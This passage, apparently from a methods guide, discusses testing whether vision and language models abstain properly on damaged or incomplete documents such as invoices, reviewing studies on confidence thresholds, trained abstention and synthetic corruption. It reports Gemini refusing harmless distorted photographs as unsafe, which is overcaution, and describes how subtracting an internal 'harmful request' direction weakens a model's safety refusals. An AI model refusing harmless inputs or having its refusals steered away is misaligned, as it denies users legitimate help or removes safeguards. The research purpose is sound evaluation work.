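| Error rate without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Selective risk at a threshold of 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Median stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the evidence, because average confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804 when two thirds of the frames disappeared. That seems too harsh, since accuracy also fell only slightly, from 76.4% to 72.6%. Most questions evidently didn't need the missing frames, so a two-thirds drop in confidence would have left it far too low. The old threshold kept the error rate where it was, as it should, though with about 27 fewer right answers out of 300. Ortiz illustrates the problem with a question about two dogs that the model got wrong from six frames with a confidence of 0.70, but the threshold of 0.71 would have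 withheld that answer.

Other results in the study further support Ortiz's conclusion. In a separate run, Ortiz measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. With the full set of frames, average confidence was 4.7 points above accuracy. The gap grew to 8.8 points when the model saw only the first half of a video and 8.5 when it saw only the second half. The model was therefore somewhat more overconfident when it had missed part of the action.

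Heavy image compression, by contrast, raised the error rate by just 0.6 points when no threshold was applied. Coverage fell by a sixth under another corruption family but barely changed under compression, so testing compression alone would have given false reassurance. The study covers only one model, which is no longer recent. Each selective risk is based on about 160 to 190 answers above the threshold, so it is uncertain by at least four points either way. Nobody labelled which questions were still answerable from six frames, so the fall in coverage could be warranted abstention, over-abstention or both.

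Still images show similar differences between corruption families. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on photographs with electronic noise, blur or compression, each at five severities. They asked the models to state their confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On 36 easy questions, the gap grew sharply with noise for Claude and Gemini, but only slightly with blur or compression. On 29 hard questions, it grew with all three corruptions. A confidence threshold tuned on easy questions about blurred and compressed photographs would probably have been too lenient for noisy ones.

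In one case, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With moderate noise in the image, it reported nothing unusual on the sheep, also with 95% confidence, so no confidence threshold can separate the two answers.

Refusals varied by family too. On the easy questions, the three models refused noisy photographs at similar rates, but GPT-4 Vision refused far more of the blurred ones than the other two. The question sets are tiny, and the accuracy figures at high severity cover even fewer questions because Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded refusals. They also report eight safety refusals in which Gemini blocked a harmless photograph, most likely because the distortion made it resemble explicit content.

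The effect of permission to abstain may not transfer either. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, asked several models to sort 1,000 noisy photographs into ten everyday categories, such as cats and cars. With an ordinary prompt, accuracy fell as the noise increased. When the prompt allowed the answer "unknown" for ambiguous images, the models abstained more often on noisier photographs, and accuracy on the rest was much higher, nearly perfect in several settings. But that accuracy covers only the photographs the models classified, so it doesn't measure the over-abstention rate.

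The same approach failed on photographs of galaxies, and Wang and Nalisnick attribute this failure to a lack of specialist knowledge. To support this explanation, they had a model describe the same image several times. The descriptions varied for a noisy everyday photograph but not for a galaxy on which human annotators disagreed about the spiral arms, so the model apparently didn't detect the ambiguity. This check needs no labels, so a firm could run it on a new type of document before paying anyone to label it.

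### Whether trained abstention carries over

A model trained to abstain on random passages may only have learned to recognise irrelevant text. Testing it on questions from other sources is one way to check. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) ran such a test on a model of about 3 billion parameters, trained to say "I don't know" and explain what was missing.

Liang and colleagues first trained the model on 4,600 worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning on a set of problems, about 30% of which had no answer. On unanswerable problems, the model received 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly naming what was missing. It lost a point for abstaining on an answerable problem. Liang and colleagues built their own test, Abstain-Test, largely from the same groups of questions as the worked examples. They also tested the model on Abstain-QA and SelfAware, which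 were not used in training.

| | Abstain-Test | Abstain-QA (unseen) | SelfAware (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall before training | 9.4% | 30.0% | 82.3% |
| Abstention recall after training | 68.1% | 40.1% | 91.4% |
| Over-abstention rate before training | 18.8% | 15.3% | not reported |
| Over-abstention rate after training | 20.4% | 16.8% | not reported |

The gain shrank from 59 points on the familiar material to ten and nine points on the unseen tests. Training removed about half of the missed abstentions on SelfAware, where there was little room for improvement, but only about a seventh on Abstain-QA. Over-abstention rose by only 1.5 points on Abstain-QA, so the improvement there was real but modest. Without an over-abstention rate for SelfAware, the higher recall there could simply mean that the model became more cautious.

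Much of the gain on Abstain-Test may have come from learning the form of reply that the test required. Before training, the model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's recall from 9.4% to 59.2%, with an over-abstention rate of 23.2%. Training added nine points to that, about the same as its gains on the unseen tests. A transfer test of trained abstention should therefore include a well-prompted version of the untrained model, to show what the training itself contributes.

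Results for larger models also varied widely between tests. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 52.2% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test, 63.8% in SelfAware and 9.1% in Abstain-QA. Qwen2.5 32B had higher recall than its 7B version on Abstain-Test but lower recall on SelfAware. These differences are a reason to measure abstention recall on the intended kind of question before using it to choose a model. All three tests are mainly in English, and Liang and colleagues did not test damaged documents.

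Training on one reason to abstain might also affect others, if a model handles them the same way internally. Itai and colleagues looked for such shared handling in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They studied three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, a question about an invented person or work, and a harmful request. For each reason, they wrote pairs of requests that differed in only one phrase, such as "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" with and without the year that identifies which film.

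Each layer of this model produces a list of 2,560 numbers as it processes a request. Itai and colleagues averaged these lists separately over 64 requests that call for abstention and over their 64 partners, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space. Adding this direction while the model processed a request made it abstain more, and subtracting it made it abstain less. Adding it also increased over-abstention for all three reasons, so this kind of intervention can raise recall and still be bad for the user.

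Changing the direction for ambiguous questions also changed abstention on invented subjects, but not on harmful requests. Changing the direction for either invented subjects or harmful requests affected abstention on all three kinds. In one example, subtracting the direction for harmful requests led the model to name an actress for a film role that it had previously said it couldn't recall. Weakening safety refusals in this way could therefore lead a model to invent more answers to harmless questions.

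The directions overlapped only slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.16 between ambiguous questions and invented subjects, 0.19 between invented subjects and harmful requests, and 0.09 between ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance. But it is weak evidence that a model has one general mechanism for holding back, which training on any kind of question would strengthen.

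Itai and colleagues tested only two small models and no corrupted input, and they say that transfer to other data remains untested. The two noisy versions of an invoice in the four-cell design would be suitable pairs for extending their method. A tester with access to the model's internals could compute one direction from lost digits and another from missing pages, then check whether pushing along the first direction changes how often the model abstains when pages are missing.

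## How synthetic corruption misleads, and how to check for it

Damaging documents with a program makes it easy to build a large test, but the damage may differ from what occurs in real documents. The test will overstate how well models abstain if they can exploit the difference, and understate it if the program does more harm than people and scanners do. Adding a few test items exposes most of these problems, and a small sample of naturally damaged documents helps expose the rest.

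### Abstaining because the page looks damaged

Suppose a test has only two of the four cells, intact invoices with a total and blotted invoices without one. Suppose also that a model abstains on 80% of the blotted invoices and 5% of the intact ones, which looks like good recall with very little over-abstention. The tester then adds the other two cells, intact invoices without a total and blotted invoices with one.

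| Abstention rate | Answerable | Unanswerable | Added by missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Noisy | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Added by noise | 65 points | 70 points | |

The model has mostly learned to abstain when the input is noisy. Noise raises the abstention rate by 65 to 70 points, while missing evidence raises it by only five to ten. If the four cells are the same size, abstention recall is 45% and the over-abstention rate is 37.5%.

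Even those five to ten points may be due to chance. With 100 independent items per cell, the ten-point difference between the two noisy cells has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so the model may not be responding to the missing total at all. Reducing that margin to five points would require about 570 items per cell, or fewer if each pair of items comes from the same invoice and the model tends to treat both alike. The effect of the noise is large enough that 100 items per cell are plenty to establish it.

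A tester can also check individual pages by moving the damage. For example, the tester can place the same blot over the total in one copy of an invoice and over the supplier's phone number in another. When asked what the firm owes, a model that reads the page should abstain only on the first copy.

### Unanswerable items that are too easy

When the unanswerable items are blank pages or leaflets, a model can get them right by checking whether the page is on topic, without looking for the total. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, showed how badly this can turn out. They trained T5, which predates current chatbots, on data from Neeman and colleagues, which paired every unanswerable question with a random passage.

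They then had ChatGPT write harder passages. For the question of which actor plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, one passage praises the performance without naming the actor. Another names the actor, Jack Gleeson, but describes him painting in his Dublin apartment and doesn't mention the role. The table shows how often the larger of their two T5 models abstained.

| Unanswerable items in training | Random passage | Discusses the question, omits the answer | Mentions the answer, ignores the question |
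|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

A tester who used only random passages would have reported 98% recall for a model that almost never abstained when the passage was on topic. The remedy was to also train the model on unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, which annotators wrote after reading a passage that does not answer them. These questions share a topic with their passages, so the model could no longer rely on topic alone, and what it learned carried over to ChatGPT's passages.

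The near-perfect result in the second row calls for some caution because it covers only unanswerable items. ChatGPT wrote all the hard passages and none of the answerable ones, so a model that abstained on anything in ChatGPT's style would have done just as well. Testing on ChatGPT passages that do contain the answer could have ruled this out.

In another experiment, the passages discussed the question and then mentioned the correct answer without connecting the two. The larger T5 model abstained on 0.4% of these passages and gave the correct answer from the passage on 70.7%. A tester who marked only correctness would have given those answers full credit, even though the passages didn't support them.

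To check for this, an evaluation can report recall on near misses separately. Besides last year's invoice from the same supplier, these could include a quotation for the same goods, or an invoice with a subtotal but no total or tax. If recall is 95% on leaflets and 40% on near misses, the model is matching topics. Each near miss also needs a similar-looking answerable partner, such as this year's invoice in the same layout, or a model could learn to abstain on anything from that supplier.

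### Flipped letters and fluent changes

Programs that corrupt text usually work on letters, because letters are easy to change. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared these changes with fluent ones, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one or rewriting it in casual English. GPT-4o made the changes and people checked them. The table gives the average share of items on which a change altered whether the model was right.

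| Change | Resolving pronouns | School maths | Following instructions | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.5% | 0.8% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Capital letters | 7.6% | 2.2% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Active to passive | 26.2% | 2.6% | 9.8% | 7.7% |
| Casual style | 15.8% | 4.0% | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| Negation | 24.4% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 7.4% |

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent changes generally disturb models more than corrupted letters do. They note exceptions for finding names, where capital letters are a useful clue, and for following instructions, where models mistook capital letters in an instruction for a request about capitalization.

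The score measures instability, which isn't quite the same as harm. If a change makes six answers out of 100 wrong and four others right, the score is 10%, although accuracy has dropped by only two points. The changes being compared also differ in strength, because a spelling change affects a letter or two while a change of style can rewrite the whole sentence. Adding "not" often changes the correct answer, so those items test whether the model noticed the word. Changing a sentence to the passive voice gives the fairest comparison because it keeps the meaning. The gap for that change is large for pronouns and small for maths.

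None of this measures abstention, but it suggests that a test made only of typing errors will miss some of the damage that matters. A badly translated letter or a phone transcript can read smoothly and still confuse a model. One check is to add a casual rewrite of each clean invoice, with the same total. If the model abstains more often on the rewrites than on the originals, unfamiliar wording is enough to make it abstain.

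The human checks in *FLUKE* are worth copying. For the classification tasks, four annotators labelled each changed item without seeing the original label, and could choose an option such as "Not sure". Otmakhova and colleagues dropped the items for which annotators chose that option. In an abstention test, those items would be candidates for the unanswerable cells.

### Whether artificial noise predicts real noise

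Researchers have not settled on a definition of a "natural" error. According to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), some count the mistakes of language learners or scanning software, while others insert real misspellings into new sentences. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) took the second approach in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. From corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, they collected 9,370 pairs of English words that differ by one character. Although these misspellings are real, a program decides where to insert them.

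Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, call that kind of noise synthetic, because the errors are out of context. For a closer match to real use, they put 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages through three interfaces:

- Typing: three people retyped the questions without seeing what they typed. The artificial version changed a letter in about a quarter of the words to a neighbouring key.
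- Speech: three people read the questions aloud and Google's software transcribed them. In the artificial version a computer voice read them.
- Translation: software translated professional German versions of the questions into English. The artificial version used software to translate the English questions into German and back.

The table shows how many points two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, lost from a score of about 84.5 on clean input. The score is an F1 that measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, not abstention.

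| Interface | BERT, artificial | BERT, real | RoBERTa, artificial | RoBERTa, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 11.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Speech | 7.6 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| Translation from German | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

The artificial typing errors overstated BERT's loss by a factor of four, and the computer voice understated it by more than half. Severity explains much of this. The typists damaged about 9% of the words, while the artificial errors damaged 25%. Transcripts of human speech had 31% of their words wrong, compared with 17% for the computer voice. A tester can lower the rate of artificial typing errors to a realistic level, but making a computer voice as unclear as human speech is harder.

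Ravichander and colleagues also tested two weaker models and found that all four ranked in the same order under artificial and real noise. They suggest that artificial sets can therefore help in choosing a model, even though the sets give inaccurate estimates of how much performance it will lose. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most of that order already appears on clean questions. The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is more informative, because they were level on clean questions and RoBERTa did better under every kind of noise. When the four models are ranked by how much performance they lost, the orders under artificial and real noise match only for speech.

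The study leaves out unanswerable questions, but its speech errors are relevant to abstention. Ravichander and colleagues looked at 50 questions that BERT answered correctly in their original form but not after transcription. The transcript was meaningless for 28% of them and had lost a name for another 10%. A careful reader probably couldn't answer many of those, so the model should have abstained on them. A cleaner computer voice would produce fewer such transcripts, so a test built with it might contain too few unanswerable questions as well as too little noise.

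More realistic synthetic typing errors don't necessarily better predict how a model will perform on real ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that imitates typing on a real keyboard. It hits neighbouring keys, swaps letters typed by different hands, and damages long words more often. People judged an average of 10.0 of its 15 English sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for a program that ignores the keyboard. Zhao and colleagues then tested a small Gemma model on errors from both programs and on the Wikipedia misspellings. The table gives its scores on two of the five tasks.

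| Task | Words damaged | Naive program | Wikipedia misspellings | Keyboard program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Maths | 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Maths | 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Reading | 10% | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
| Reading | 40% | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Reading | 70% | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |

Zhao and colleagues say the keyboard program's effect was generally between the other two, but it was the mildest of the three in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Across all 15, its scores differed from those for the Wikipedia misspellings by an average of 4.7 points, compared with 2.6 for the naive program. At 10%, the only realistic level, the two programs were about equally close to the Wikipedia misspellings.

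This result is tentative. The keyboard program leaves numbers unchanged, which makes maths problems easier. The Wikipedia pairs include some words that editors replaced with a different word, which is worse than a typo. The result also comes from only one small model. Even so, a generator whose errors look natural to people still needs to be checked against real errors.

The program leaves numbers intact, which suits answerable items because it preserves the total. But it can't corrupt the total, so the tester has to make unanswerable items another way.

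Earlier work on machine translation found that training on artificial errors didn't prepare a system for real ones. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, looked at about 40 real German errors. A third were words spelled by sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were omitted letters. Their artificial noise imitated neither kind. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added missing and extra letters to the training noise and recovered 20% to 50% of the performance lost to real misspellings, though they saw no clear gain on Reddit posts. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, proposed measuring the kinds and rates of errors in human-corrected texts and generating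 noise to match. That seems the right approach for a firm with a few hundred corrected documents.

So artificial noise can give a rough idea of which model handles corrupted input better, but it is a poor guide to how much performance a model will lose. These comparisons don't show whether it predicts abstention.

*NoiseQA* doesn't cover scanned documents, where the pattern of the damage matters as much as the amount. Randomly changing 2% of characters damages about 11% of six-digit totals, as calculated earlier. If a fold in the paper wipes out whole lines instead, and 2% of lines are lost, the error rate is the same but only about 2% of totals are lost. A tester can measure the real pattern by printing clean invoices, folding and staining them, putting them through the firm's own scanner and software, and comparing the output with the originals.

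### Replacements that give themselves away

Replacing a word or figure at random often produces something absurd, which a model can spot without understanding the page. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for computer code, using diffusion language models, which can revise any part of a text instead of writing it from left to right. Their test replaces a symbol, name or number in a working program with another of the same kind, such as changing "n < 2" to "n < 0". It keeps only the programs that then fail their checks, because some replacements do no damage.

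Zhang and colleagues trained a model to treat wrong symbols as doubtful by showing it random replacements. Since the test also used random replacements, the model might have learned to recognise only those. So they rebuilt the test with replacements from the base model's top five predictions for each position. In one set of programs, this made the replacement operators about 975 times as probable as random ones.

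In all 12 combinations of data set and error type, the trained model still beat a comparison model trained on the same data without the random replacements. But its lead in ranking a real error as the most doubtful spot fell by about half, so that lead had partly depended on the errors being implausible.

Their results on natural errors are more worrying. When the models tried to repair their own incorrect programs, they all did so badly that the test couldn't distinguish between them. Those programs differed from the reference solution by a median of 59 tokens, compared with one for the artificial errors. Some of that difference may only be a different way of writing the program, but single replacements are clearly much easier to repair.

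The study measures finding and repairing errors, not abstention, so it only suggests what might happen with invoices. Suppose a file holds two undated versions of an invoice for 12 office chairs, one for €1,480.00 and the other with an altered total. If the altered total is €7.32, the mismatch is hard to miss. The correct label may also change from "abstain" to "answer", because a careful reader could dismiss €7.32 as a mistake and answer €1,480.00. If the altered total is €1,840.00, the reader can't tell which version is correct, so the model should abstain.

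To check for this, the tester can show people the original and altered lines side by side and ask which one a program changed. If they answer correctly much more than half the time, the replacements are too obvious. The tester can also write a plausible and an implausible version of each conflict, confirm that both are unanswerable, and compare the model's recall on the two. A large drop on the plausible versions means the model was relying on absurdity to detect the conflicts.

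### The generator's habits

A language model leaves its own patterns in the test items it writes. Abdumalikov and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to put the answer in quotation marks or brackets, and that when the answer was a number, it kept opening with "This number represents" or a similar phrase. They noticed both patterns by reading the output and added instructions to stop them, but less visible patterns could easily remain.

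Quirks in synthetic data matter most when they correlate with the label. If a language model writes the unanswerable invoices and the answerable ones come from the firm's files, a model that has seen examples can sort them by style. Simple programs can cause the same problem. A script that deletes the total may leave a double space that marks every unanswerable page.

To check whether the pages leak the label, the tester can train a simple classifier to predict it from the page alone, without the question. The tester should give the classifier only crude features, such as word counts, punctuation, length and spacing, and test it on pages from source documents it hasn't seen. On 200 pages with equal numbers of each label, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and chance alone will rarely raise that above about 57%. If the classifier gets 75%, the tester should find out which features it used and remove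 those cues from the pages. This check is separate from the question-only check described earlier, which detects leaked answers.

A model may also do better on items it wrote itself. RefusalBench has several models check each item to guard against self-evaluation bias, but bias can also come from the model that writes the items. Otmakhova and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their items and also tested it on them. They found no clear relation between how well GPT-4o made a type of change and how well it handled that change. This is some reassurance, but it compares types of change, not writers. A more direct check is to have two models each write half of the items, for both labels, and see whether each does better on its own half than the other model does.

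### What synthetic tests do well

Testing only on natural documents has its own problems. If a real invoice has a blot, nobody may know what was under it, so the tester can't tell whether a model's guess was right. There is also no copy of the page with the blot somewhere else, so it is hard to separate the effect of noise from the effect of missing evidence. And invoices with lost totals may be so rare that a clerk has to read thousands of pages to find 100.

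A synthetic test has known originals, and its labels are much easier to establish. The tester controls the severity and, unlike with natural errors from public sources, can make fresh items when models may have memorised the old ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic misspellings relatively well because their training data contained similar ones.

In *WILDS*, a collection of data sets with natural changes between training and use, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argue for using both artificial and natural tests. They say that models can withstand artificial image corruption and still fail on images from a different data set. But they also value artificial tests for isolating one cause at a time, and cite work in which training on artificial blur helped models handle photographs with real blur.

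### Validating the set on natural damage

A few hundred naturally damaged documents are too few for a full test but enough to show whether the synthetic set is badly wrong. The tester should do the following for each important corruption family.

1. Draw documents at random from what the firm receives. Asking clerks for memorable examples would miss the damage that nobody noticed. About 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable items is a reasonable target. If 5% of damaged documents have lost the total, finding 100 of them means going through about 2,000.
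2. Have two people label each item from the damaged page and whatever else the model will see. Only then ask the supplier for the original. It settles the correct answer, but it must not change the label.
3. Make a synthetic twin for each item, with a similar layout, the same family and label, and about the same amount of damage.
4. Run at least three models on both sets with the same prompt, and include a cautious one and a bold one.
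5. Write down beforehand which differences would count as a failure.

The table shows invented results for three models.

| Model | Recall, synthetic | Over-abstention, synthetic | Recall, natural | Over-abstention, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 85% | 10% | 78% | 14% |
| Q | 75% | 8% | 70% | 12% |
| R | 92% | 6% | 55% | 35% |

P and Q do slightly worse on the natural set, but the differences are within the margin of error. With 100 items in each set, two rates near 80% must differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If all three models had behaved like P and Q, the tester could use the synthetic set to compare them and roughly estimate their rates. If all three had lost 20 points of recall and kept their order, the set would still be useful for comparisons, but its rates would be too optimistic to publish as forecasts.

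The tester should discard the synthetic set because of model R's results. Recall minus the over-abstention rate measures how well a model separates the two kinds of page. R scores 86 to P's 75 on the synthetic items, but only 20 to P's 64 on the natural ones. That is a swing of 55 points, from 11 ahead to 44 behind, with a margin of error of about 21. Anyone who chose a model by the synthetic results would have picked R, the worst of the three on natural items.

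A reversal of that size is enough reason to discard the family, even if the other models agree well. Another sufficient reason is a model that abstains at different rates on the two kinds of synthetic page but equally often on both kinds of natural page. A reversal within the margin of error is only a reason to collect more natural items.

The tester can look at what R relied on, repair the generator and try again. The second attempt needs a new natural sample, because the repairs will have fitted the generator to the old one. If the second attempt also fails, it is better to drop the synthetic items for that family and report only the natural sample, even though its margins of error are wide.
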